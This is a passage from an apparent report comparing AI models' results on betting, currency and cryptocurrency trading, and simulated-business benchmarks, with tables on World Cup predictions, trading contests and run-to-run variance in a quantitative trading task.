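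The World Cup order is uncertain. Wang and colleagues drew 10,000 random sets of 104 matches from the real ones, and Claude came first in 53.6% of the sets. Across five ways of adding up the points, three different models came first. In the second half of the tournament, for example, Seed scored 386 points to Claude's 383.

This resampling shows how much the order depends on the particular matches, but not how much a model's answers would change if it repeated the test. The nearest available check is to compare the three models that took both World Cup tests:

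| Model | Correct results, betting test | Correct results, points test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69 | 69 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 | 66 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68 | 64 |

The two tests used different instructions and gave the models different information, yet no model's total changed by more than five. A model's ability to pick winners therefore seems fairly stable, partly because most matches have a clear favourite and the models usually chose it. In the points test, the six models picked the bookmaker's favourite in 86% to 90% of matches.

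Wang and colleagues also criticise the models for picking only 8 to 14 draws when 27 matches were drawn. Most of this shortfall is probably because the models had to choose one result per match, and a draw is rarely the single most likely result. In the betting test, which asked for probabilities, the four models gave draws an average chance of 23% to 24%, close to the actual 26%.

### Trading currencies and cryptocurrency

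Financial trading is further from football betting, but models still have to turn forecasts into stakes. In HKU Business School's *Who Is the Best AI FX Trader?*, models from ten developers traded currencies in a live market for six weeks. Qwen, Kimi and Seed made the most money, GPT and GLM roughly broke even, and Claude had one of the larger losses. Kimi's result differs most from KellyBench, where it came last and lost money in all five runs.

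GPT-5.4 was cautious in this test too. According to HKU, it kept little money at risk, which limited both its gains and its swings. On KellyBench it placed the fewest bets of the five models and spent much of one run betting pennies. GPT-5.4's caution may therefore be more consistent than its rank, since a cautious model does well when most others lose heavily but only moderately well when some make money.

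In Alpha Arena, an earlier cryptocurrency trading contest held in 2025, six models started with $10,000 each and traded for just over two weeks. Four lost money, and OpenAI's ChatGPT did worst, losing 63%, according to Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can't trade crypto*.

| Test | Events | What a model could win or lose | Attempts per model | GPT or Claude ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
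| KellyBench | replayed football season | one bankroll for the season | five | GPT |
| Ding and colleagues | live World Cup | up to $100 staked per match | one | GPT |
| Wang and colleagues | live World Cup | points | one | Claude |
| HKU Business School | live currency market | trading funds | one six-week period | GPT |
| Alpha Arena | live cryptocurrency market | $10,000 | one period of about two weeks | Claude |

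GPT finished ahead of Claude in three of the five tests and behind in two. The tests used different versions of the models, but the results don't suggest that either developer's models are reliably better at betting or trading.

AI models can also make money against a market, at least on a single question. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) converted four AI agents' forecasts of US economic growth in the first quarter of 2026 into bets at the prices on Polymarket, a prediction market where users trade with one another. All four made a profit, and three beat a well-known forecast from the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta. However, all the bets depended on one growth figure, so the four profits are much weaker evidence than profits on four separate questions would be.

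### Repeated runs of other long tasks

Real events happen only once, so the live tests cannot show whether other tasks produce a spread as wide as KellyBench's. Researchers can rerun a simulated business from the start. *Vending-Bench* (2025), which had models run a simulated vending machine business, found that some runs went remarkably well but that every model had trouble staying on task. Even the best model at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had runs that failed badly.

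The failures in Vending-Bench typically began with a misunderstanding, such as believing that an order had already arrived. The model then turned to something irrelevant or gave up on the business. Running out of memory did not seem to be the cause, since models usually stalled well after their memory was full. KellyBench has similar failures, including the eight runs in which a model declared the season over before it had ended.

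*Vending-Bench* considers a model to have mastered the test only when it earns a lot and its results vary little from run to run. Later business tests are longer and more varied. *AutoVend* (2026) lists simulations of online shops and a supermarket, and a second version of Vending-Bench that lasts a simulated year. It notes that final results reveal little about why a model did well or badly, so newer tests also trace gains and losses to particular actions.

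A wide spread does not require luck in a market. AfterQuery's *Introductory Quantitative Trading* had models from late 2025 write trading programs and measured the average size of their errors. These are the results for four of the models on a task that involved trading one stock on a schedule:

| Model | Average error over its runs | Error in its best run |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.83 | 14.83 |
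| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.36 | 16.35 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 111.40 | 7.18 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 844.74 | 0.002 |

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max got the task almost exactly right once, which was the best single run by any of the thirteen models, but eight models had a lower average error. If its average covers the five working runs that AfterQuery lists, the other four were off by more than 1,000 on average. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest average error, but its best run was less accurate than Claude Opus 4.5's.
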